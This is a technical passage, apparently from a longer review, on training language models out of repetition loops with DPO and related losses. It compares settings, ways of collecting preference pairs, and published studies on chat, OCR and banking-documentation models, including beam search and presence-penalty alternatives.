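DPO pushes hardest on rejected tokens that the model considers unlikely. Unlikelihood training pushes hardest on likely tokens, since the derivative of its penalty $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to the token's logit is $p$. It therefore pushes strongly deep inside a loop, where the repeated tokens have high probability, but it doesn't specify which tokens should replace them.

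The *Cringe loss*, which Adolphs and colleagues introduced in 2022 and Xu, Lee and colleagues extended to pairs, supplies one. For each rejected token it samples an alternative from the model's $k$ most probable other tokens. If the alternative has logit $s^*$ and the rejected token $s^-$, the loss at that position is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + e^{s^-}}$$

This raises the alternative token and lowers the rejected token by equal amounts. The amount depends on their relative probabilities, so it is close to 1 in a tight loop. In the following comparison, the alternative has probability 0.2 at the entrance to the loop and 0.005 deep inside it.

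| Downward push on the looping token | At the entrance (0.4) | Deep in the loop (0.99) | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, rejected side | 0.60 | 0.01 | The chosen token, only where the pair parts |
| Unlikelihood | 0.40 | 0.99 | None |
| Cringe | 0.67 | 0.995 | A sampled token at every position |

These figures leave out each method's overall weight. For pairs, Xu, Lee and colleagues multiply the loss by a factor that shrinks once the chosen completion is sufficiently more probable than the rejected one. They compare the two probabilities without a reference model. A tight loop can easily be far more probable than a good answer. At a probability of 0.99 per token, 600 looping tokens have a log-probability of −6, compared with −100 for a 200-token answer whose tokens average −0.5. The factor therefore stays high for much longer than DPO's.

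The sampled replacement is the weak point. Deep in a loop, the model's next-best tokens may be poor or may start another loop, and EOS is often too improbable to be among them. Xie and colleagues found that the Cringe loss could raise the probability of sampled tokens so much that the model began to repeat those instead. DPO's chosen completion is a more reliable guide, but only if it diverges from the rejected one near the loop.

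### Settings and signs of over-training

Published settings cover a fairly narrow range:

| Source | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL defaults | 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ | 3 | 8 per device |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 | 48 |
| Xie and colleagues | 0.02 to 0.2 | $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ | 1 | 128 |
| *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* | – | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 3 | 4 |

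Only the last row comes from training against loops, and it uses a learning rate at which Xie and colleagues saw repeated tokens appear. The safe range evidently depends on the model and the preference pairs. Liu and colleagues trained *adapters*, small sets of added weights, for which Hugging Face recommends a higher rate of about $10^{-5}$.

A larger $\beta$ makes the gradient larger at first but also makes it shrink sooner. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.05 for $\beta = 0.1$ and at 0.25 for $\beta = 0.5$. Once the log-ratios differ by 20, it has fallen to 0.012 and 0.00002, respectively. Xie and colleagues point out that $\beta$ limits only this difference. It doesn't directly stop both completions from losing probability together, so raising it doesn't fully protect against displacement.

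Reasonable starting settings are $\beta = 0.1$, one epoch, and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for full training or $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for adapters. Liu and colleagues saw no significant gain from further epochs on the same pairs. The Ling Team found that adding more responses to the same prompts slightly lowered performance, so it is better to add new prompts. If the loop rate is still falling at the end of the epoch, the developer can train longer or raise the learning rate.

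TRL logs most of the values that reveal over-training. The loss and `rewards/accuracies`, the share of pairs in which the chosen completion has the higher log-ratio, are poor guides because both can look perfect while the model deteriorates. `rewards/chosen` is more useful. It equals $\beta \log \rho(y_w)$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ a value of −1 means that the log-probability has fallen by 10. Spread evenly over a 200-token answer, that fall makes each token about 5% less probable, which is tolerable, but over a 10-token answer it makes each token about 63% less probable. A steady fall in `rewards/chosen` that continues after the loop rate has levelled off is a reason to stop training.

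Falling `entropy` is a sign of squeezing because it means the model is concentrating its probability on fewer tokens. Logs cannot replace generated text, so every few hundred steps the developer should generate answers to held-out prompts and record the loop rate, the share that end with EOS, the average length and the accuracy on a task unrelated to loops. If single tokens repeat, stray symbols appear or answers suddenly become short, the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint. Among checkpoints with similar loop rates, the earliest is usually best because it has drifted least from the original model.

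## Pairs taken from the model's own output, and what training on them achieved

To train a model against loops, a developer needs looping completions to use as rejected examples, and the model itself is the easiest source. Its own loops are also less likely to cause squeezing than loops it would never generate.

### How to collect the pairs

The developer takes prompts like those that users send and generates completions with greedy decoding or a low temperature, which Pipis and colleagues found make loops likely. The token limit has to be high enough for a loop to develop. Raising the share of completions that loop from 2% to 10% would reduce the number of generations needed for a thousand looping examples from 50,000 to 10,000. Some of the prompts should also go through the normal sampler, because the loops that users see may differ from those that appear under greedy decoding.

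Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a January 2026 post about a small reasoning model, describes a recipe that takes both the chosen and the rejected answer from the model's own output. The company generated six answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, five sampled and one greedy. The answer that an AI judge scored highest became the chosen one. The rejected one was an answer that looped, whatever its score, or the lowest-scoring answer if none looped. If each answer looped independently with probability 0.15, about 62% of prompts would have at least one looping answer. The real share is probably lower because loops cluster on hard prompts, and on the hardest ones all six answers may loop. On the company's test prompts, the loop rate fell from 14.98% after SFT to 4.32% after DPO.

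Loop detection needs different thresholds for rejected and chosen completions. A false alarm on the rejected side teaches the model to avoid a correct answer, such as a proof that uses the same expression many times, so the developer should reject only clear loops. On the chosen side, it is better to discard anything that looks even slightly repetitive and to require that the text end with EOS. A completion that hit the token limit without repeating should not be used on either side until someone has checked whether it just needed more tokens.

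The good completion can come from the same model, a stronger model or a person. Resampling at a higher temperature takes little compute and produces text to which the model already assigns fairly high probability. But if the model never gets past a hard step, all its samples may be bad, and only an outside answer can supply the missing step. The 2025 study *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* examines when a model's own text is the better training material and finds that the requirements change during preference training, so a developer may need both sources. In either case, a program, a judge model or a person has to check that the chosen answer is correct, because DPO trains the model to prefer whichever answer is labelled as chosen.

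Loops can also come from other sources. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* uses loops that its developers wrote, and *DeLoop* (2026) uses the repeated actions of AI agents.

The next step is to remove near-duplicate prompts and pairs in which both answers are poor. The developer can also shorten long loops to a few copies and delete any false EOS token. The prompt types need balancing, because one type can easily supply most of the loops, and a dataset made up mainly of contest problems may teach the model little about loops in tables. The dataset also needs some pairs in which the rejected answer is shorter, since otherwise length alone distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

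After training, the developer measures the loop rate again with the same decoding settings, on prompts that supplied no training pairs. The publisher of *qwen35 9b antidoom qlora*, a set of adapters against loops, found that 70 of the 100 test problems had also supplied training pairs, so it repeated the measurements on 153 unused problems and withdrew two earlier claims.

The trained model will probably still loop sometimes, and a second round can collect pairs from the loops that remain. Xu, Lee and colleagues tried a second round of DPO with a Llama model on general instructions, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 50.2% to 53.6%. They didn't test a second round of DPO on repetition.

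### Chosen text from a decoder that blocks repeats

In a 2023 experiment, Xu, Lee and colleagues built 49,285 pairs from GPT-2 Medium's one-sentence continuations of web text. They used greedy decoding to produce the rejected continuations, each of which repeated three tokens from its own earlier words or from the context. They produced the chosen ones with a decoding remedy, *beam blocking*, which is beam search that forbids such repeats.

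They trained on these pairs with three losses: DPO, Pairwise Cringe and Binary Cringe, which treats the two texts in a pair as separate good and bad examples. They then decoded greedily on test contexts, counted the repeats and measured how much the wording of the output overlapped with the human continuation.

| Model | Repeated three-token sequences per response | Overlap with human text (F1) |
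|---|---|---|
| Before training on pairs | 15.21 | 0.1165 |
| Binary Cringe, first round | 1.18 | 0.1125 |
| Pairwise Cringe, first round | 1.39 | 0.1236 |
| DPO | Close to the human figure | Higher than before training |
| Human text | 0.892 | – |

An extra copy of a ten-token sentence adds about ten repeated sequences, so the untrained model's 15 repeats correspond to one or two duplicate sentences per response. Training with any of the three losses removed nearly all the repeats, which suggests that the pairs mattered more than which loss was used. The losses differed more in their side effects, with Binary Cringe lowering the overlap with human text and the other two raising it.

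Training on these pairs moves the effect of a decoding setting into the model's weights. Beam blocking needs several candidate texts at each step and a program that checks them for repeats, while the trained model produces similar text with plain greedy decoding. Anyone who later runs the model benefits without needing to know about the setting.

The chosen texts can also contain errors caused by the decoding remedy that produced them. Beam blocking prevents a three-token name from appearing twice, although human responses contain nearly one repeat on average. This hardly matters in one sentence of web text, but it would make many chosen answers wrong in code or arithmetic. N-gram blocking lowers arithmetic scores while it is switched on, and training on such answers could make that loss permanent. A gentler remedy such as DRY, followed by a check for correctness, should produce better chosen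 texts.

Xu, Lee and colleagues didn't run the untrained model with beam blocking on the test contexts, so it isn't clear whether the trained model writes better text than the decoder used to produce its training data.

### Logged loops and a perplexity filter

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, searched an archive of requests and answers from their company's chat models for two kinds of fault. A *cycle* is text that repeats until the context is full. A *repetition* is milder, either a string of more than 20 characters that occurs at least seven times or one of more than 100 characters that occurs at least twice in a row. Kutalev and Markoff paired the faulty answers with newly generated answers to the same requests that had neither fault, which gave about 40,000 pairs.

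Because the archive contained answers from several models, many pairs might have been unlike anything that the model in training would write. To find the suitable ones, Kutalev and Markoff used *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is to a model, per token:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)\Bigr)$$

A perplexity of 5 corresponds to an even choice among five tokens at every step. The researchers had their 7-billion-parameter model answer ten types of requests, such as summaries and translations, and calculated the perplexity of each answer. For each type, they set the limit at the value that 95% of the answers fell below. They kept a pair only if both texts were below the limit for its type. About 7,000 pairs remained for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 6,000 for a 29-billion-parameter model.

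They had already tried the filter on general preference data. After DPO on about 200,000 unfiltered examples, the model beat the original by 57 to 43 in side-by-side comparisons but got worse at some types of task. With about 380,000 filtered examples from a larger pool, the result was 64 to 36, and the model got slightly worse at two of the ten types. With about 11,000 pairs in which the model itself had written both answers, the result was also 64 to 36, and it got worse at none. The three runs used different numbers of epochs, and one used a different learning rate, so the data may not explain all of the differences in results. Even so, the small set did as well as one 35 times its size, which is a good reason to prefer a model's own text when it is available.

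The filter is less selective for loops than for ordinary answers, because loops have very low perplexity whichever model wrote them. Suppose another model wrote 200 tokens with a perplexity of 20 under the model in training, then looped for 1,800 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each. The perplexity of the whole text is only about 1.4, so it easily passes. When the rejected text contains a long loop, the filter therefore mainly tests the chosen answer. Calculating the rejected text's perplexity only up to the start of the loop would make the filter test both sides.

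The test used requests on which the company's models tend to loop:

| Model | Cycles, before → after DPO | Repetitions, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.19% → 0.42% | 11.7% → 3.55% |
| 29 billion parameters | 9.41% → 2.42% | 20.43% → 8.71% |

DPO made both faults 2.3 to 5.2 times rarer in both models. The larger model looped more than the smaller one, both before and after training. To choose the training settings, Kutalev and Markoff ran standard tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge and dropped any setting that lowered the scores, so the improvement didn't come with a general loss of ability.

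The paper doesn't report how many requests the test contained. With 1,000 requests, the smaller model's cycles would have fallen from 22 to 4, which is convincing, but with 240 they would have fallen from 5 to 1, which could be luck. The paper also doesn't report whether the training pairs excluded the test requests. If they did, the drop in repetitions is large enough to be credible even with a few hundred requests.

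### Loops in page transcriptions

The most detailed trial concerns optical character recognition (OCR), the transcription of scanned pages. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained five open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to transcribe documents in Brazilian Portuguese as JSON, with separate fields for the header, margin, footer and main text. Loops in this task often begin where the page is repetitive. In one example, a model transcribes a table of test results as an endless row of 2s and 1s, and in another it repeats the dotted lines of a table of contents without stopping.

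Each model first went through SFT on transcriptions written by large AI models and spot-checked by people. For DPO, Cardoso and colleagues used 23,726 pages, about two thirds of which had already been used in SFT. Four models that had done well after SFT each transcribed every page, and the reference transcription was the fifth candidate. A large AI judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored each candidate from 0 to 1,000 on completeness, accuracy, formatting and correct JSON, and the researchers averaged the four scores.

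Five candidates form ten pairs, so there were 237,260 possible pairs. The selection rules depended on the better candidate's score:

| Score of the better candidate | Lead it needed over the other |
|---|---|
| 900 or more | At least 200 points |
| 800 to 899 | At least 400 points |
| Below 800 | None was enough; they discarded the pair |

The reasoning behind these rules is that two poor texts give the model nothing worth imitating, and two texts of nearly equal quality push it in conflicting directions. Cardoso and colleagues retained transcriptions that looped as rejected texts wherever they could. The final dataset had 49,170 pairs.

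They don't report how many of those pairs contained a loop, but it was probably a small minority. If the four models looped on 1 to 2% of pages, they produced about 950 to 1,900 loops. Each loop could appear in at most four pairs, so pairs with loops made up at most 8 to 15% of the dataset. The remaining pairs matched a good transcription with a worse one, so the training also taught general transcription quality.

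Dharma-AI, the company behind the study, describes the rejected texts as the SFT model's own failures in a later post, *Direct Preference Optimization Beyond Chatbots*. This is only partly accurate, since the candidates came from four models and the study trained five. The weakest model, gemma-3-4b, was probably not among the four, so it learned from other models' loops. It still had the largest drop in looping pages, which suggests that loops can be useful as rejected texts even when another model wrote them.

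### From percentages to pages

The test set, which the company published as *DharmaOCR Benchmark*, has 496 pages, none of them used in any training stage. The models transcribed them at temperature 0 with a limit of 8,192 tokens. A page counted as looping if its transcription hit the limit and contained repeated text. The quality score averages two measures of agreement with the correct transcription, one based on characters and one on word sequences.

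The table below converts the published percentages into page counts. The probability column gives the probability, from Fisher's exact test, that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between SFT and DPO.

| Model | Looping pages, untrained | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Probability by chance | Quality score, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 168 (34.0%) | 80 (16.1%) | 20 (4.0%) | Below 0.001 | 0.640 → 0.654 |
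| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 13 (2.6%) | 8 (1.6%) | 1 (0.2%) | 0.04 | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3 (0.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 7 (1.4%) | 0.09 | 0.819 → 0.793 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12 (2.4%) | 8 (1.6%) | 5 (1.0%) | 0.6 | 0.904 → 0.906 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 7 (1.4%) | 5 (1.0%) | 2 or 3 (0.4% or 0.6%) | 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.928 → 0.927 |

The study's headline figure, an 87.6% reduction in loops, comes from Nanonets, where the number of looping pages fell from eight to one. One looping page in 496 is compatible with a true loop rate of about 1%. The average reduction of 59.4% is no more reliable, because it gives olmOCR, which had five looping pages after SFT, the same weight as gemma, which had 80. olmOCR's loop rate after DPO is 0.40% in one of the study's tables and 0.60% in another, a difference of one page that changes the relative reduction from 60% to 40%.

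Only gemma's improvement is clearly more than chance. The Nanonets result is borderline, and weaker than it looks because the study makes five comparisons. However, all five models improved. The four other than gemma went from a combined 37 looping pages to 15 or 16. If their results were independent, chance would produce a drop that large less than 1% of the time. DPO on these pairs therefore very probably reduces loops, but the results don't show by how much in a model that already rarely loops.

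Cardoso and colleagues also write that they chose the DPO settings partly by benchmark performance, but elsewhere they write that they did not use the benchmark to choose models. If they did use it, the results are slightly too favourable.

### When fine-tuning adds loops and DPO costs quality

SFT made Qwen2.5-VL-3B loop on 16 pages instead of 3, a rise that chance would rarely produce. Dharma-AI's explanation is that the model before SFT was too generic to write long structured transcriptions, so it seldom got far enough to loop. This is plausible, since SFT raised its quality score from 0.549 to 0.819, but the company doesn't report transcription lengths. When Cardoso and colleagues trained adapters instead of all of Gemma's weights, SFT also raised the number of pages on which it looped, from about 168 to 258. SFT may therefore create the loops that DPO then has to remove, and a developer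 can check this by measuring the loop rate before and after SFT.

The same post asserts that reducing loops did not lower quality. This is wrong for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose score fell by 0.026 during DPO, more than any other model's score rose. Over 496 pages, that drop equals losing about 13 perfect transcriptions, even though nine fewer pages looped.

Gemma's score also rose little relative to the number of loops removed. The gain of 0.014 is equivalent to about seven perfect transcriptions, while 60 fewer pages looped, which works out to 0.12 per page that stopped looping. Either most of those pages were still transcribed poorly without the loop, or other pages got worse. The loop rate alone would not have revealed this problem. The averages can't distinguish these explanations, so the formerly looping pages are worth scoring separately.

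Compressing a model after training can bring loops back. When Cardoso and colleagues reduced most of the Nanonets model's weights to four bits, it looped on 55 pages instead of 1. One 8-bit format left the count at 1, and another raised it to 9. Anyone planning to run a compressed model should measure loops on that version.

### What loops cost a server

Cardoso and colleagues also measured how loops affect a server. They ran the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one GPU with vLLM, which processed up to 30 pages at a time. A page whose output loops until it reaches 8,192 tokens takes up one of those 30 slots for much longer than an ordinary page. It also uses more GPU memory as the output grows, because vLLM stores intermediate results for every token so far, which leaves room for fewer pages at once.

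They recorded the processing time for three collections of documents. They then estimated how long processing would have taken without loops by assigning each looping page the average time of the pages that did not loop.

| Collection | Measured time | Estimated time without loops | Average time for an ordinary page, no loop running → loop running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 min | 19.5 min (10% less) | 54.6 s → 73.2 s |
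| 2 | 11.2 min | 10.8 min (4% less) | 30.8 s → 52.8 s |
| 3 | 7.3 min | 4.2 min (42% less) | 9.9 s → 11.4 s |

The 42% saving reflects close to a worst case for time lost to loops. In the third collection, the ordinary pages finished almost three minutes before the end, and the GPU spent the rest of the time on a few loops. A busy server would fill the free places with new requests, so it would lose much less time. The last column shows that ordinary pages take longer while a loop is running, but the loop may not be the only reason. Dense pages, which take long anyway, may come in the same part of a collection.

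In the main experiment, fewer loops didn't always make processing faster. After DPO, the average time per page fell by 16% for gemma and 5% for Nanonets, hardly changed for olmOCR and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and rose by 7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When only one or two pages in a hundred loop, preventing loops evidently saves so little time that other changes in the output can outweigh it.

### When the rejected text is always longer

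If the rejected text is the longer one in every pair, a model can reduce the loss by learning either to avoid loops or to stop early. Both also lower the loop rate, so the measured improvement doesn't show which one the model learned.

Preference training often introduces a bias towards longer answers. Kutalev and Markoff trained a separate model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. On summaries, it agreed with human judges 72% of the time when the better answer was longer, but only 34% when it was shorter, although they had balanced the training data for length. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists this bias among the known weaknesses of DPO itself.

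None of the three studies reports the length of normal answers before and after DPO. The OCR results are the best indirect evidence of whether DPO cut answers short, because a transcription that stops early misses text and scores lower. Scores were stable or higher in four of the five models, so those models probably didn't just learn to stop early. Their training pairs also included incomplete transcriptions among the rejected texts. The lower score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B may come from missing text or from more errors. In the GPT-2 experiment, the greater overlap with human text also suggests that the model didn't just learn to stop early, but this is weaker evidence because the responses were only about a sentence long. The Moscow team's standard tests mostly require short answers, so they would hardly show whether longer answers were cut short.

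One way to reduce the bias is length normalisation, for which the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) from Liquid AI gives the margin as

$$\frac{\beta \log \rho(y_w)}{|y_w|} \;-\; \frac{\beta \log \rho(y_l)}{|y_l|}$$

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of a small model for financial documents, uses this form because 447 of its pairs would otherwise be "winnable on length alone". For loops, where the division also weakens the push on the entry token, it is better to fix the data by shortening the loops and adding pairs in which the rejected answer stops too early. The developer should then take the prompts whose answers didn't loop before or after training and compare the answers' lengths. If the answers became much shorter and less complete after training, part of the improvement comes from early stopping.

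### The comparisons that are missing

All three studies compare the model after DPO with the same model before it, but the later model has also had more training on good text. DPO's chosen side raises the probability of clean answers, which may reduce loops on its own. SEER, for instance, reduced loops without any rejected texts. The studies lack a control model trained only on the chosen answers for the same number of steps. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) includes such a control, training one model only on repaired text and another to prefer the repaired text to the repetitive original.

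A further control for DharmaOCR would be to train only on the pairs without loops. If loops fell just as much, the general quality pairs would account for the reduction, and collecting loops would be unnecessary. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) isolates the effect of the training method instead, by using the same repetitive and clean texts for DPO and for a method that corrects single tokens.

The three studies also lack a comparison with a well-tuned decoding remedy on the same prompts, and none of them tried a penalty. Dharma-AI argues correctly that penalties leave the cause of the loops in place, but a user cares about the transcription. OCR would be a demanding test. Weidmann and colleagues point out that hard blocking is unworkable where a model must copy passages word for word, and a page may contain the same row or heading several times. DRY might also damage such pages, but it would probably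 stop an endless row of 2s and 1s. It needs no pairs, while Cardoso and colleagues used eight H200 GPUs to generate and score their candidates and four for the final training.

When loops are rare, a simple retry could work as well as DPO. After SFT, olmOCR looped on 5 of 496 pages. A program could stop those five transcriptions after a few repeats and rerun the pages at a higher temperature or with another model. If that fixed three of the five, two pages would still loop, the same number as after DPO.

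## Pairs with loops written in, tested beside beam search and a presence penalty

The three studies that used pairs from models' own output didn't compare DPO with a well-tuned decoding remedy. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, Wang, Zou and Min of the Chinese company Sunline tested both on the same three failures. They wrote the loops in their training pairs themselves instead of collecting them.

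### Three loops in a documentation system

Sunline's system documents the Java code of banking transactions. For each method, a language model lists the other methods it calls, describes its business rules in Chinese, and turns those rules into a flowchart in PlantUML, a language for drawing diagrams from text. The model looped in all three jobs:

- **Business rules:** The model described the checks a bank makes before it releases a hold on an account. After some sensible rules, it began pairing every type of restriction with every type of release, always with the same error message. From rule 17 on, it kept repeating the same six rules under new numbers.
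- **Method calls:** The prompt asked for each call only once. The model listed `BizCommonUtil:copyProperties` seven times, added a correct new line, repeated the old one three more times, added another new line, and then repeated the old one to the token limit.
- **Diagram code:** PlantUML needs one `endif` for every `if`. The model wrote a plausible chart with nested conditions, then kept writing `endif` until it reached the limit.

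Without loops, a batch of 20 transactions took about 28 minutes. (The paper also gives 28 minutes as the time for a single transaction, but at about seven seconds per call that is enough time for 240 calls, a plausible number for 20 transactions.) When the server loaded the model's fine-tuned adapter separately, 8 of 10 batches looped and took 100 to 160 minutes. With the adapter merged into the model's weights, 3 of 4 batches looped and took 40 to 70 minutes.

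In the main experiment, 17 of 22 batches (77.3%) looped under greedy decoding. The loop rate per completion must be far lower. For example, if a batch has 240 calls and each has an independent 0.6% chance of looping, about three in four batches will contain at least one loop.

### Writing the rejected answers

A developer who writes the loops can choose how many copies they contain and where they start, and can build a dataset from a few known failures. Wang, Zou and Min followed four steps:

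1. They turned a failing example into variants with the same pattern, so that the model would not simply memorise the original.
2. They checked that the model also looped on the variants.
3. They used the correct answer to each variant as the chosen completion.
4. They wrote rejected completions with 2, 4, 8 and 16 copies of the repeated text.

The main risk with artificial loops is that the model would never have produced them, in which case DPO concentrates probability on the model's top choices. The second step reduces this risk.

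Here is one of their pairs for business rules, translated from Chinese and slightly shortened. The code manages certificates that prove a customer's deposits.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| 1. If the operation is a reprint: | Same |
| 1.1 Add 1 to the print count | Same |
| 1.2 Add the copies requested to the total issued | Same |
| 1.3 Create and update the certificate record | Same, then seven sub-steps |
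| 1.4 Mark the request as in use | Same |
| 2. If the operation is a cancellation: | Same |
| 2.1 Update the sub-contract | Same, then 16 more steps |
| (End) | "Set the record's update flag to updated", again and again under new numbers |

The two answers diverge after step 1.3, but the rejected answer doesn't start looping until after 30 numbered steps. The whole chosen answer has seven steps, so training on this pair also teaches the model to leave out detail. This may be undesirable, because the paper's reference answer for another business-rule task has three levels of detail. The rejected text was probably the model's own output with the number of repetitions adjusted, and the chosen text came from another source.

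The pair for method calls is much cleaner. Both answers start with the same four lines, and the fourth is `BizCommonUtil:copyProperties`. The chosen answer then adds `Collectors:toList` and ends, while the rejected one repeats the fourth line. The shared lines cancel in the DPO loss, so training acts directly on the choice between adding a new line and repeating the last one.

In the diagram pair, the rejected answer opens eight conditions and then writes at least 18 `endif` lines, the first eight of which are correct. The chosen answer divides the chart into blocks and closes most conditions soon after opening them. A model could learn from this pair to write flatter charts, which rarely need a long row of `endif` lines, without learning when to stop writing them in a deeply nested chart. That would help with Sunline's diagrams but might not help with other nested code.

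The method-call pair is the best pattern to copy. A developer can take the correct answer, cut it after a line where the model tends to get stuck, and repeat that line. The developer can then test whether the model loops there by having it continue from the shared opening.

Wang, Zou and Min trained on four A100 GPUs, using 16.8 GPU-hours for business rules, 15.2 for method calls and 18.0 for diagrams. They don't report $\beta$, the number of pairs, or the model's name and size, so another team could not repeat the experiment from the paper alone.

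### Beam search with and without early stopping

Wang, Zou and Min ran whole batches with greedy decoding and with beam search that kept five candidates:

| Decoding | Batches with loops | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 17 of 22 (77.3%) | 91.9 min |
| Beam search, early stopping off | 6 of 10 (60%) | 73.5 min |
| Beam search, early stopping on | 0 of 20 (0%) | 27.8 min |

Beam search without early stopping was not clearly better than greedy decoding, since chance alone would produce a difference this large about 40% of the time. The effect of early stopping is far too large to be chance, and it was similar with other numbers of candidates. Early stopping reduced the share of batches with loops from 45% to 5% with three candidates and from 55% to 0% with ten.

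The settings that the paper lists match an older interface of vLLM. There, early stopping ends the search as soon as the chosen number of candidates, here five, have reached their end. It is off by default, and the search then continues until a better candidate is very unlikely. MindNLP's *beam_search*, a port of Hugging Face's code, contains a typical version of this rule. It scores each candidate $y$ by its average log-probability per token,

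$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

and keeps searching while the best unfinished candidate scores higher than the worst finished one.

When beam search scores candidates by average log-probability per token, a loop can keep it running to the token limit. Suppose a finished answer has 200 tokens and a total log-probability of −60, so its score is −0.30. Another candidate has the same total after 200 tokens but then adds 600 looping tokens with probability 0.99 each. These lower its total only to −66, so its score is −66/800, or −0.083. The looping candidate therefore scores higher than the finished answer, and its score keeps improving as the loop gets longer.

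Early stopping prevents this by ignoring the scores of unfinished candidates. Suppose after the last correct `endif`, another `endif` has a probability of 0.5 and the correct next line has 0.4. Greedy decoding writes the extra `endif`, and each copy makes the next one more likely. Beam search keeps both versions, and the correct one soon reaches EOS. Other candidates may leave the loop after one or two extra copies and end too. Once five candidates have ended, the program returns the best one and discards those still looping.

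Beam search fails if no ending ranks high enough to remain among the candidates. Deep in a tight loop, EOS is too improbable to remain, and *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* proves that beam search can then continue forever. The returned answer may also contain an extra `endif` or two, which would break the diagram without counting as a loop. Wang, Zou and Min report no quality score for the beam-search output, so it isn't clear how often this happened.

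Their own explanation is a mathematical model of the chance that a candidate loops. From it they derive a minimum beam width for a 95% chance of escape:

$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1 - 0.95)}{\log 0.77} \right\rceil$$

They give the result as about 3.2, but the formula yields 12. Five candidates were enough in the experiment, so the formula is a poor guide to the beam width. It also treats the candidates as independent, although they usually share most of their text.

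### Why beam search helped here

Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search encourages loops, and Sunline's results without early stopping are consistent with that finding. With early stopping, beam search still favors probable text, including loops, but it ends before a loop can be selected as the output.

The task probably also helped. The web pages in the GPT-2 experiment allow many continuations and have no obvious place to end. Holtzman and colleagues point out that beam search repeats less when the input largely determines the output, as in translation and summarisation. Documenting a given method is closer to those tasks, and a correct list or diagram has a clear end.

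Other research confirms that the stopping rule matters, though not for loops. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, compared two common versions of beam search on news summaries. One stops when it has found as many finished candidates as the beam is wide, as early stopping does. The other continues until all of its top candidates have ended. The scores measure overlap with human summaries:

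| Decoding | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 30.7 | 34.3 |
| Beam search, continues until all top candidates have ended | 28.0 | 33.1 |
| Beam search, stops at a full set of finished candidates | 30.3 | 34.4 |
| Beam search, stops at half a set | 31.2 | 35.4 |

Stopping beam search sooner improved the summaries, and the longest search did worse than greedy decoding. In translation, however, Kasai and colleagues got slightly better results from searching longer. Developers should therefore test early stopping on their own task and report which version of beam search they used.

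### The cost of beam search, and its availability

Beam search with five candidates needed 62.5 GB of GPU memory for intermediate results instead of 12.5 GB. The paper's main results give its time per batch as 27.8 minutes, about the same as a greedy batch without loops, but the cost analysis gives 33.2 minutes, which is 18.6% longer than such a greedy batch. Both times are far below the 92 minutes that greedy batches took on average, but for a system that rarely loops, it matters whether beam search adds 18.6% or almost nothing.

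A developer may not be able to copy the settings, because vLLM has deprecated the older interface and the current version has no early-stopping setting for beam search. By default, beam search still ranks outputs by average log-probability, so a loop can outrank a finished answer. Setting the length penalty to 0 makes it compare total log-probabilities. In the example above, the finished answer would then win with −60 against the loop's −66, though this setting doesn't by itself make the search stop sooner.

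Settings can also fail to reach the engine. Sunline sent its requests through FastChat, a separate serving program, which at first did not pass the sampling parameters on to vLLM. Logging the values the engine receives would reveal such errors.

### Why the penalty worked on only one failure

For business rules, a presence penalty was enough to stop the loops. In two runs of 30 cases each without a penalty, the model looped in 4 cases and 9 cases. With a penalty of 1.2, it didn't loop in any of 30 cases. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance is about 0.002 when compared with the run that had 9 loops, but 0.11 when compared with the run that had 4.

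Wang, Zou and Min also tried other values of the presence penalty and had people judge how complete and accurate the rules were. The loop rate fell from 13–30% without a penalty to 8–15% at 0.5 and 1–3% at 1.0, and it was zero from 1.2 upwards. Quality was highest at 1.2, where it was 2% above the level without a penalty, and lowest at 2.0, at 5% below. The small gain may be noise, but the drop at 2.0 is plausible because a business-rule description has to repeat field names.

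The paper marks the penalty as ineffective for method calls and diagrams but gives no figures. It probably fails there because the correct way out of the loop starts with a token that has already appeared, so the penalty lowers the scores of the looping token and the correct one equally. In the method-call example, the next correct line starts like earlier class names. In the diagram, it starts with a colon, as many earlier lines do. In the business-rule loop, the model mainly needs to stop, and EOS hasn't appeared in the answer, so the penalty makes stopping relatively more likely.

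### What DPO achieved on the three failures

DPO nearly eliminated all three loops in the test cases. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on the true loop rate after training, assuming that the cases are independent and that one method-call case still looped.

| Failure | Test cases | Before DPO | After DPO | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules | 30 | 13–30% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Method calls | 25 | 60% | 2% | 18% |
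| Diagram code | 28 | 45% | 0% | 10% |

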